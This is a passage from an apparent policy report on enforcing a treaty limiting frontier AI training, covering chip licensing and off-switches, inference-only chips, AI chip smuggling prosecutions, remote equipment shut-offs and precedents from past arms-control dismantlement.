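Estimates from 2024 were fairly optimistic. Petrie thought engineers could build a first firmware version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that the firmware might reach new and existing chips within a year. He expected more secure hardware in two to four years. Scher and Thiergart thought one kind of FlexHEG device could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

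Later estimates are longer. Scher and colleagues use the estimate of two to five years for on-chip mechanisms from the CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips in the meantime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, estimates 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment. On that schedule, a project that began now would take full effect in the first half of the 2030s. According to the survey, chips with built-in networking limits do not yet exist.

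Developments since 2024 have been more modest. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location, and said it could not be used to shut them off. Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware licensing may have been right about the engineering, but it depended on a manufacturer wanting to do the work.

A firmware update could in principle add licensing to H100s already in use, since public documents suggest that they have most of the security features Petrie's firmware design needs. But the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests that regulators could require it by law or make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These are reasonable incentives for a cloud company, but someone building a secret cluster would ignore them.

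*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a long transition in which much of the world's computing capacity stays outside any such controls, although the share outside them would fall as new chips spread. That share could fall quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would account for half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40. However, a violator needs only 10,000 chips without an off-switch, and a treaty that slowed chip production would also slow the fall in their share.

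### Who holds the keys

Petrie leaves open who should sign the licences. He thinks it should probably not be the chip companies, which might avoid refusing a licence for fear of bad publicity. He suggests that several regulators could share the power, for example by requiring two-thirds of them to sign each licence. This would make it harder for a thief with one stolen key to issue valid licences.

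Shared keys could also change how vetoes work in a treaty. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can each block a penalty. If every licence needed both countries' signatures, either could instead shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Who could shut down an accused country's chips | Effect if one key-holder refuses without good reason |
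|---|---|---|
| The accused country's own | Nobody outside it | None, unless the country refuses itself |
| Both the United States and China | Either of them | The chips stop |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral body | The accuser and the neutral body together | None |
| Any eight members of a 15-member council | Any eight members who refuse | None |

The version with a neutral body looks the most practical, because an accused power could not avoid the penalty with its own signature and an accuser could not impose it alone. The neutral body would in effect judge each dispute, so both governments would need to trust it a great deal. They would also need to trust the process that put the keys into the chips.

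A government that can disable a rival's chips might be tempted to strike first. In a military crisis, it could refuse to renew licences to cripple its opponent's intelligence analysis, logistics and banking, then claim that it suspected a breach. If both countries' chips depended on both signatures, the other side could refuse in return, and each would lose the use of its chips as the existing licences ran out. That should discourage an attack between equals, but it would deter a country much less if it relied less on AI or had a large stock of older chips without switches.

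Longer licences would give governments more time to settle a dispute, but they would also give a violator more time to train models. Exempting military and other essential chips would reduce the temptation to strike first, but would leave unlicensed hardware that a government could use for a forbidden training run. None of the designs resolves these trade-offs, which depend on how much the parties trust each other.

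The keys would be a target. According to Petrie, destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips that depend on them. He recommends encrypted backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft. Even so, an expiring licence creates a wartime danger that a stop command does not, because an enemy could shut down chips without any keys by cutting communications for long enough.

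### The dispute over backdoors

Governments and companies were already arguing about these risks in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors.

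A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement against both backdoors and kill switches. He argued that they create single points of failure, help hackers and hostile states, and damage trust in American technology. Like many critics, he cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. CNAS also treats the chip as a warning, because its backdoor gave officials access to private data.

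The security objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to some designs than to others. If a chip accepts a stop command, an attacker can try to forge one. Petrie's design uses expiring licences, so a thief who stole the keys could keep forbidden chips running but could not order a shutdown. Its security blocks also don't need to read the owner's data. Petrie admits that a flaw in the blocks could still stop legitimate work. Outsiders could trust them only after examining how they are designed and manufactured and how the keys are handled.

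CNAS answers the general objection by noting that many devices already restrict their users. Apple's iPhones block unauthorised software, and some chip companies sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. The comparison is limited because Apple's customers choose to buy an iPhone and no foreign government controls the restrictions. A treaty would at least make the off switch public and let both sides inspect it. This might answer the objection that the switch is a secret backdoor, but not the objection that a rival government could turn off a country's computers.

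Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers could turn to competitors' chips that lack a switch. CNAS proposes to compensate manufacturers by exempting secure chips from new export restrictions, and Petrie thinks the feature could open markets that are now closed. A treaty that required the same switch in American and Chinese chips would remove most of the competitive disadvantage.

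The US Chip Security Act would require location checks for exported AI chips, but not an off-switch. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group followed with a House version. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that export-controlled AI chips have a way of verifying their location before they go abroad. Exporters would have to report chips that had moved without permission or showed signs of tampering, and the department would study further security features. Location checks could help reveal that the 10,000 chips were missing, but would not stop them from working.

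American politicians have since become more interested in shutdowns. Ji and colleagues link to an executive order on an AI kill switch that California's governor issued in September 2026 and to several proposals in Congress. These measures are meant for incidents when an AI system is causing harm, and some would let officials order a shutdown. They could help develop the technology, but a domestic switch controlled by the US government would probably confirm the Chinese government's suspicions about American chips.

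### Chips that cannot train

Another approach would avoid the need for a switch. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but are of little use for training them. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed this in a working paper in October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. The plan is for a pause in frontier training of about ten years, joined by both the United States and China.

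An inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training requires. Holliday says designers could also limit it to approved models. A violator whose chips are seized may still have a copy of a forbidden model, but could not run it on chips limited in this way. Holliday claims only that training on inference-only chips would be impractical, so how well they prevent it would depend on the design. Developers increasingly train models by having them generate many answers and reinforcing the good ones, and inference chips would presumably be good at generating the answers.

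The most restrictive version builds one model into the chip permanently. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites press reports that the start-up Taalas had made such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. It also cites reports that the chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. The chip reportedly produces up to 17,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. In China, researchers at several institutes and the chip company Cambricon proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). The United States and China therefore both have some of the necessary expertise, although a small model is much easier to build into silicon than a frontier one.

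According to the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can adapt its chip to a new model in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers. If that is right, factories could produce chips for an approved model fairly quickly, but also for a forbidden one, so inspectors would have to watch the factories closely. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen also call for strict monitoring of chip manufacturing.

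A ban on new training-capable chips would also keep a pause from becoming less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two rival powers, finds that if computing capacity keeps growing, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. Inference-only chips would let the AI industry expand without adding much to the capacity for such a project.

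Under the plan, governments would register the vast majority of existing chips, verify that they were not training new models, and phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Fithian thinks owners would be easy to trace because a business that buys $10 million of computers normally reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. This should work for most companies, but a government hiding its own cluster would have no such reason to report it.

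Some training-capable chips could remain in what the Mint article calls scientific preserves, under international control and for declared research. Enforcement would become simpler once the others were gone. If inspectors found 10,000 training-capable chips outside a preserve, they would not need to prove how the chips had been used, because possessing them would itself be a violation.

The paper treats a cluster of that size as less of a threat than the drafters of the 2025 treaties do. Fithian says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The hidden cluster would need at least three to five years to do the same work, even if its chips were as fast. By this standard, a violator would have to hide an enormous operation for a long time to pass the frontier. The same cluster could exceed the MIRI agreement's training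 limit in three days. The thresholds differ because the proposals are trying to prevent different things, and more efficient training methods would gradually make the larger one less safe.

Fithian concedes that the tools for verifying existing chips are still in development. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if governments did not trust these tools, they could, as a last resort, switch off or physically disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. They would then lose the income from running existing models and the ability to train new ones. Replacement chips that could only run inference would make this much easier to accept, but Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that work on such chips had to start early.

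## Recorded chip seizures and remote shut-offs

Governments already seize AI chips from people who violate export controls, though not under a treaty. Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to send the most capable chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces that rule, and its agents have stopped several shipments before they left the country.

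### Operation Gatekeeper

US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, and the court papers describe the seizures almost day by day. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a shell company near Houston, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. The local US attorney called this the first conviction in a case of AI chips diverted abroad, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, and Benlin Yuan, the head of a Beijing IT company's Virginia subsidiary. The Wire China reported that both had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, so the claims about them below are allegations.

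Hsu bought his chips from Lenovo and lied about who would use them. His first lot of 60 baseboards (circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each) cost $10.8 million and reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore in late 2024. In February 2025 he tried to send 32 more baseboards through Atlanta, where BIS agents found false shipping information and detained the shipment.

The loss made him reroute chips through warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. The export papers listed the chips as adapters. Investigators traced five shipments relabelled at these warehouses and think the chips went to Canada and then to China.

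Agents found the largest stock because a logistics company representative told them on 10 May 2025 about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way, according to Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan. Two days later an undercover agent watched two workers changing labels, and one said this was for "export purposes". The next day BIS moved everything to a government-controlled warehouse.

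BIS took three days to reach the chips after receiving the tip, about as long as the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need for a forbidden training run. It could act this quickly because the warehouse was on American soil and no council had to vote. The chips were also switched off and packed in boxes.

The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods, and BIS let them think so. One of them offered $1 million for the chips' return. On 27 May six people, whom Yuan had allegedly recruited, opened every box and checked the contents against a list, and the money arrived in a bank account that the US government had set up. When three trucks came for the chips the next morning, BIS agents openly detained the shipment. The formal notice of detention went out on 3 June, three weeks after BIS had first taken the hardware.

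Agents followed a smaller batch of 85 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with help from one of Yuan's employees, who sent them photographs of the boxes, the labels he had removed and the shipping document. The paperwork first listed a German buyer and then a Taiwanese one. On 6 June BIS told the freight company that it was detaining the shipment, which was about to fly out of Newark.

It was hard to tell who owned the chips from New Jersey. A lawyer claimed them for a company registered in Colorado, but in notes reproduced by Fox, the smugglers described that company as a shell that would not survive a serious investigation. They also attributed about 100 of the chips to a different owner, and an invoice on one pallet named an Australian buyer. After the detention, members of the group discussed drafting new contracts and claiming that the chips were for use inside the United States. A treaty body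 that seized the hidden cluster could face a similar mix of forged and honest claims, and the innocent foreign investor would have to distinguish their claim from the others.

Fox and O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, the matching statement against Gong, accuse the defendants of breaking the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the federal smuggling statute. Neither agent names the power BIS used to hold the goods, but the 2018 act lets the Commerce Department inspect, detain and seize controlled items that it believes are about to leave the country illegally. Detention keeps the chips where they are, and the owner loses them permanently only after forfeiture, a separate legal process.

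When the two agents signed their statements in late 2025, the chips were in government storage. Neither statement mentions a decision to sell, destroy or return them. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and many of the seized chips were H200s. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis said in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* that prosecutors still had to enforce the law as it stood when the smuggling took place. Treaty bodies would face the same problem whenever they revised their thresholds. If the new limit allowed the confiscated hardware, the former owner would have a fairly good argument for getting it back.

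### What the dollar figures cover

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says the government seized over $50 million in assets. The subtitle describes these only as advanced chips, while the text describes them as "Nvidia technologies and cash". The $160 million figure in most headlines about the case is the value of the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export.

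| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $160 million | Chips exported or ordered for export, October 2024 to May 2025 | Department of Justice |
| About $100 million | Chips that the US attorney said his office had kept from going overseas | KEDT |
| Over $50 million | Everything seized in the wider investigation, apparently including cash | Department of Justice |
| About $30.3 million | Hardware from the New Jersey warehouse | Fox |
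| About $663,000 | The 85 A100s | Fox |

Dividing $50 million by $160 million, which gives almost a third, does not show what share of the chips agents caught. Some of the New Jersey hardware came from a retailer in Massachusetts and was probably never part of Hsu's $160 million. The $100 million also seems to consist mostly of orders that never shipped, since Hsu actually bought $60 million or more from Lenovo, according to the agents' statements.

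The individual seizures don't add up to $50 million either. At the average price in Hsu's second order, the 32 baseboards from Atlanta were worth about $6 million. Adding the two batches that Fox gives values for and the $1 million ransom brings the total to about $38 million. The other $12 million or more could be cash or shipments that the two statements leave out.

For a treaty, the amount of computing capacity matters more than the price. The New Jersey goods included 91 H200 baseboards, which hold 728 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at about the same speed. With the loose H200s, the A100 hardware and some boards that agents could not identify, the goods probably came to between 1,000 and 1,200 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the hidden cluster. The smugglers expected them to fit in three trucks, so moving the whole cluster of 10,000 would take at least 30,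 and more if the chips were still inside their servers.

### Other cases in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a front company called Janford Realtor. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* counts 50 H200s among the chips that arrived. According to the Justice Department's announcement, which is the better source on this point, those 50 were in one of two shipments that law enforcement stopped, though about 400 A100s had got through earlier. That makes the case a partial success, since agents stopped the newer chips but not the older ones.

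A larger case became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. He was indicted for smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 to buyers that included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. If the charges are true, one trader moved hardware worth close to the estimated price of the hidden cluster, and the authorities arrested him about two years after the chips had gone.

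Prison sentences can be short compared with the value of the trade. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Punishing the seller also takes nothing from a buyer who already has the chips.

Other governments have stopped or punished this trade under their own laws, which do not always fit it well. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth $390 million, alleging that they had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore could not seize the servers because, according to its law minister, they had gone on to Malaysia. He said he did not know whether they had stayed there.

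Malaysia responded by requiring a permit, from July 2025, to export American high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. This gives its customs officers a reason to stop a shipment, which they may have lacked before. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports to China of the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip.

China has also policed imports of these chips, with a different aim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips, at a time when the government wanted companies to buy domestic ones. That December, regulators were reportedly considering requiring Chinese buyers of H200s to explain why a domestic chip would not do. The United States and China were thus both trying to keep some of the same chips out of China. Their customs services might be able to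 cooperate on a treaty if each government still saw an advantage in stopping the chips.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds the same methods across five American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. These methods don't require much technical skill, but the buyers depended on ordinary freight companies, and several of the seizures began with something a freight company knew or had recorded.

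### How much gets through

Seizure records cover only the smuggling that someone caught. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chipmakers, and divert some of them to China. The researchers gave each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges (Monte Carlo simulation) to see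 how the totals varied.

The inputs came largely from press reports, including one of a single order for 2,400 H100s, so the result extrapolates from a few known cases. As a separate check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, which is compatible with the median. But the two figures measure different things, and CNAS considers the listings patchy and probably unreliable. The estimate's very wide range is a better guide than its median.

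Most of the seizures can't be compared with this estimate. BIS took the Atlanta and New Jersey chips in 2025, a year the model does not cover, and the Lui and Singapore cases give only dollar values, not chip counts. Hsu's first lot can be compared, because it left the United States in 2024 and held up to 480 chips, about 0.3% of the median estimate and 5% of the low one. Nobody intercepted any of it, but one shipment is far too few to estimate a detection rate.

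Even so, the estimate is discouraging for a treaty. If the median is roughly right and most of the chips were similar to H100s, a buyer who collected one smuggled chip in 14 could have assembled the hidden cluster in a year. CNAS attributes the smuggling partly to underfunded enforcement. It calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. A treaty would make some of the enforcement easier, since China would have promised to help look for the chips.

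### How far the seizures resemble a treaty penalty

In the American cases, the government had jurisdiction over the place where the chips were, so it could send its own agents, use its own courts and arrest anyone who interfered. The holders were companies and individuals without armies. These export enforcement cases offer almost no guidance on how to take chips from a government that refuses to give them up.

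A government would also be harder to surprise than a smuggler. BIS held the New Jersey chips for two weeks before the smugglers realized who had them, but an accused government would have some warning under either inspection route in the 2025 drafts. A worker would also take a greater risk by reporting a secret state project to a foreign inspector than by reporting a smuggler to the police.

The seized shipments were small compared with a modern data centre. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Hsu's were unlikely to supply the 100,000 to one million chips that frontier development needs. But the MIRI agreement sets limits far below the frontier. Hsu ordered more than 7,000 chips, about 70% of the hidden cluster and enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four or five days. Customs officers would therefore matter much more under that agreement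 than under one that applied only to the largest projects.

### Equipment disabled from afar

Remote shut-offs could in principle disable equipment that police cannot reach. In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation. CNN reported that GPS tracked some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters, which had been locked remotely.

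This was an actual shut-off, although the details come from an unnamed local contact. It is also a rare case in which a state's soldiers held the machines, beyond the reach of Ukrainian police. The contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the machines would be worth something as spare parts even if the consultants failed. Someone who holds a locked machine has plenty of time to work on it, and a government with 10,000 locked AI chips could hire better engineers than these consultants. The harvesters also had to be within reach of a signal to be shut off, and the operator of a secret cluster could block such a signal.

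A second actual case involved a service rather than stolen goods. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds a 49% stake. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's accounts, and its staff lost access to their email and the Teams messaging program. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the service and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the accounts before the end of the month.

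The suspension was quick and easy because Microsoft controlled the computers and could refuse access without entering India. But Nayara got its service back in about a week, while the European sanctions remained in force. A company with customers and staff in the violator's country can be sued there, and it may restore service before the treaty body lifts the penalty. A treaty that relied on cloud companies would probably need to protect them from such lawsuits.

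Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely shut down the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and each costs around $200 million. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that a remote shutdown was possible after American officials raised the danger of an invasion. No one is known to have used this capability. Without a public test, outsiders cannot know whether it would work during an invasion, when communications might fail, or whether engineers could reverse the shutdown afterwards.

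ASML could also disable its machines more slowly, by withholding maintenance and spare parts. The machines need both frequently and only ASML supplies them, so they would soon stop working. AI chips depend much less on their maker once they are installed. Nvidia told The Wire China that it does not support or repair restricted products, which makes smuggled chips less reliable but does not switch them off. If a violator lost access to repairs, its cluster would shrink gradually as chips failed, and a stock of spares could delay that for years.

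## Dismantlement under past arms agreements

The chip seizures and remote locks of recent years mostly affected traders, thieves and companies. Arms control is a better guide to what happens when the owner is a government, because several governments have destroyed their own weapons while foreign observers watched. Some had agreed to this in advance, under obligations they shared with other states. The cases closest to a penalty are Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, both of which had just lost a war.

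| Case | Who did the work | Who watched | Who paid | How long it took | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** (agreed duty) | Each navy, with private shipbreakers | Nobody from outside | Each state | 18 months | Smaller warships |
| **INF Treaty** (agreed duty) | Each side's own forces | The other side's inspectors | Each side | Three years | Warheads and allies' missiles |
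| **Chemical Weapons Convention** (agreed duty) | Each state with a stockpile | International inspectors | Each state with a stockpile | 26 years | Undeclared stocks |
| **Germany** (imposed after defeat) | Germans | Allied officers | Germany | Seven years | Hidden arms and training abroad |
| **Iraq** (imposed after defeat) | Mostly Iraqis | UN and nuclear inspectors | Iraq in principle, others at first | Over seven years, until inspections stopped | Weapons that Iraq had destroyed in secret |
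| **Libya** (accepted under pressure) | Libyans, Americans and Britons | International inspectors | Libya and foreign governments | Three months for nuclear equipment, 14 years for the last chemicals | Chemical shells |
| **Syria** (accepted under threat) | Syrians, then foreign crews and plants | International inspectors | Mostly foreign governments | Over two years | Part of the chemical weapons programme |

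### Ships, missiles and chemical weapons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese navies had to get rid of every such ship, finished or half-built, that the treaty did not allow them to keep. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives the rules for scrapping. Within six months of the treaty taking effect in August 1923, each navy had to remove or destroy a ship's guns, ammunition, torpedoes, range-finders and radio, along with either its side armour or its main engines. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target for gunnery practice.

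A penalty for the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could follow the same order. On the first day, a crew could remove the networking equipment and power supplies, which would stop any training run. Destroying the chips could wait until governments had agreed to it. The naval treaty also banned the transfer of warships to foreign navies, so no government could avoid its losses by giving ships to an ally. A treaty on chips would need a similar rule.

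The American navy finished nearly all its scrapping on time. TIME's *National Affairs 18th Mensiversary* lists 24 ships, some of them unfinished, that the navy had scrapped and sold by the deadline in early 1925. They had cost $197.4 million and sold for $2.26 million, just over 1% of their cost. A November 1924 cable in Papers Past's *Ships Scrapped* gives a lower figure for the total proceeds and reports that 11 unfinished ships, on which the government had already spent $154 million, sold for $616,000.

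Many of the scrapped ships were of little use to their navies. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that none of the British ones had been in full commission during the negotiations (Hansard, 1926), and the history site Navy General Board notes that many were already due for scrapping. The United States started early with seven battleships, all of obsolete types (Hansard, 1923). If a council ordered a government to give up 10,000 chips and let it choose which, the government would probably hand over its oldest. The order should therefore specify computing capacity or particular machines.

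The treaty provided for no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships are difficult to hide. It was weaker on smaller ships. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the same navies were soon competing to build them. A treaty that exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents could similarly encourage developers to build many small clusters, especially as they get better at linking separate sites.

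The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on the United States and the Soviet Union inspecting each other. They had three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* puts the total at 2,692, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each country's forces crushed, burned or blew up the missile stages and cut other parts in half while the other country's inspectors watched. During the first six months, each side could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them unarmed.

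Inspectors first spent 60 days visiting about 160 sites to check the declared numbers. The two militaries then brought the missiles to 12 elimination sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet eliminations, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last shorter-range missiles a month before their deadline. The work went smoothly partly because both governments wanted the result and each gave up weapons in exchange for the other doing the same. A government that gives up chips as a penalty gets nothing comparable in return.

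Under the INF Treaty, each side could at first make 20 short-notice inspections a year, the same number as in the 2025 AI drafts. Once the inspectors named a site, the host had one hour to stop missiles from leaving it, and the inspectors had to be there within nine hours. The AI drafts give the host 24 hours, but they let inspectors visit any suspected site, while INF inspectors could choose only from an agreed list. Access to any suspected site is more useful against an undeclared cluster.

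The INF Treaty did not cover nuclear warheads, which each side removed from the missiles and kept. It also did not cover allies' missiles, although West Germany and several Soviet allies later chose to destroy theirs. The inspections ended in 2001. NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* records American concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and the US withdrawal in 2019. The treaty had a commission for discussing such concerns, but the commission could not order Russia to destroy anything.

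Chemical weapons took much longer to destroy. *Article IV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each state ten years to destroy its stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The state normally pays for both the destruction and the inspections. The convention took effect in 1997, but the United States did not destroy the last declared munition until July 2023, bringing the worldwide total destroyed to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023).

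The American programme to destroy chemical weapons dates from 1985 but started destroying them only in 1990. By March 2004 it had destroyed just over 27% of the stockpile, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a report by the GAO, the congressional auditor. The estimated cost had risen from $1.7 billion to $11.9 billion by 1995, according to the GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995). The work was slow partly because the material was dangerous. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei 2023) quotes a citizens' representative in Kentucky who said the main challenge was persuading the military to give up incineration for a safer method.

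Chips are far easier to destroy than chemical weapons. If ten crews worked around the clock and each took five minutes to remove a chip, record its serial number and shred it, they would destroy 10,000 chips in about three and a half days. It would be harder to get into the building and to find out whether there was another one. The OPCW's total covers only the chemical weapons that governments declared, and Rozei notes that the OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks.

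### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and military aircraft, and required Germany to surrender most of its other weapons. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control chose where Germany would deliver the arms, received them and supervised their destruction, according to the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Germany supplied the labour and materials at its own expense and also paid for the commission through the war reparations accounts.

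The commission collected weapons faster than it could have them destroyed. Hansard (1920) reports that by 27 May 1920 Germany had surrendered 23,877 guns and barrels, of which 9,102 had been scrapped, and 37,262 machine guns, of which 4,002 had been scrapped. The commission had caught up by July 1922, when it counted 33,484 guns and barrels surrendered and all but 74 destroyed, according to Hansard (1922). The Germans had also destroyed 6,051 unfinished guns before the commission took control, and the commission checked the records for these guns.

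While the peace negotiations continued, the British held 74 German warships at Scapa Flow in Scotland but left German crews on board. In June 1919 the crews opened the valves and sank 52 of them. If a violator's staff kept running a data centre whose chips were in custody, they could likewise wreck the chips. That would matter little if the treaty body planned to destroy the chips anyway, but it would ruin a plan to return them or give them to someone else.

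Germany surrendered large numbers of guns but did not disarm completely. *Germany's Obligations*, a 1933 press account in Papers Past, quotes a control commission report that governments had kept secret since 1927. The report described hidden arms and a militarised police force. The German army also trained with tanks and aircraft at secret bases in the Soviet Union, out of the commission's reach. A government under an AI treaty could similarly place its chips or rent computing capacity in a country outside the treaty.

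The Allies were also divided, with France pressing for stricter control than Britain. *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the supervision regime among their main disagreements. Inspections largely stopped in 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and the commission left in January 1927. When Germany began to rearm openly in 1935, the former Allies did not force it to stop.

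### Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the fullest precedent for dismantlement as a penalty. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) made a formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting its terms. Among other terms, Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, along with related components, research sites and factories.

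The wording let the Council treat each kind of weapon differently. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological weapons to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), but it had to destroy the missiles itself while UNSCOM watched. Its weapons-usable nuclear material went to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "custody and removal". The AI drafts mention only relinquishment. The wording used for Iraq would suit the hidden cluster better, because it would let inspectors remove the chips, have the power equipment destroyed on site and leave the building to its owner.

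UNSCOM could also choose additional sites to inspect, whereas the AI drafts require a council to approve each challenge inspection. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and the UN Secretary-General had 45 days to propose a plan. Once the Security Council approved the plan, Iraq had another 45 days to surrender its chemical and biological weapons and destroy its missiles.

Destroying Iraq's banned weapons and facilities took years. At Muthanna, the country's main chemical weapons site, Iraqi workers burned mustard gas and neutralised nerve agents from 1992 to 1994 under the supervision of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). UNSCOM eventually recorded the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of agent. Iraqi crews also blew up buildings at the nuclear weapons site of Al Atheer in 1992 and demolished the biological weapons plant at Al Hakam in 1996. Using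 Iraqi labour allowed UNSCOM to stay small, but the work could then stop whenever Iraq refused to provide workers.

The nuclear material needed foreign transport. The IAEA sent the unused highly enriched uranium to Russia in 1991. The used reactor fuel was dangerously radioactive and required heavy shielding, so the last of it didn't leave until February 1994. Chips could be shipped out much sooner, on ordinary cargo aircraft.

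A later resolution made Iraq liable for the full cost, but sanctions had stopped most of its oil exports, so UNSCOM depended at first on contributions from other governments and on frozen Iraqi assets. After the UN allowed some oil sales in 1996, a small share of the revenue paid for inspections. An AI treaty body would need its own initial funding, even if it later charged the violator.

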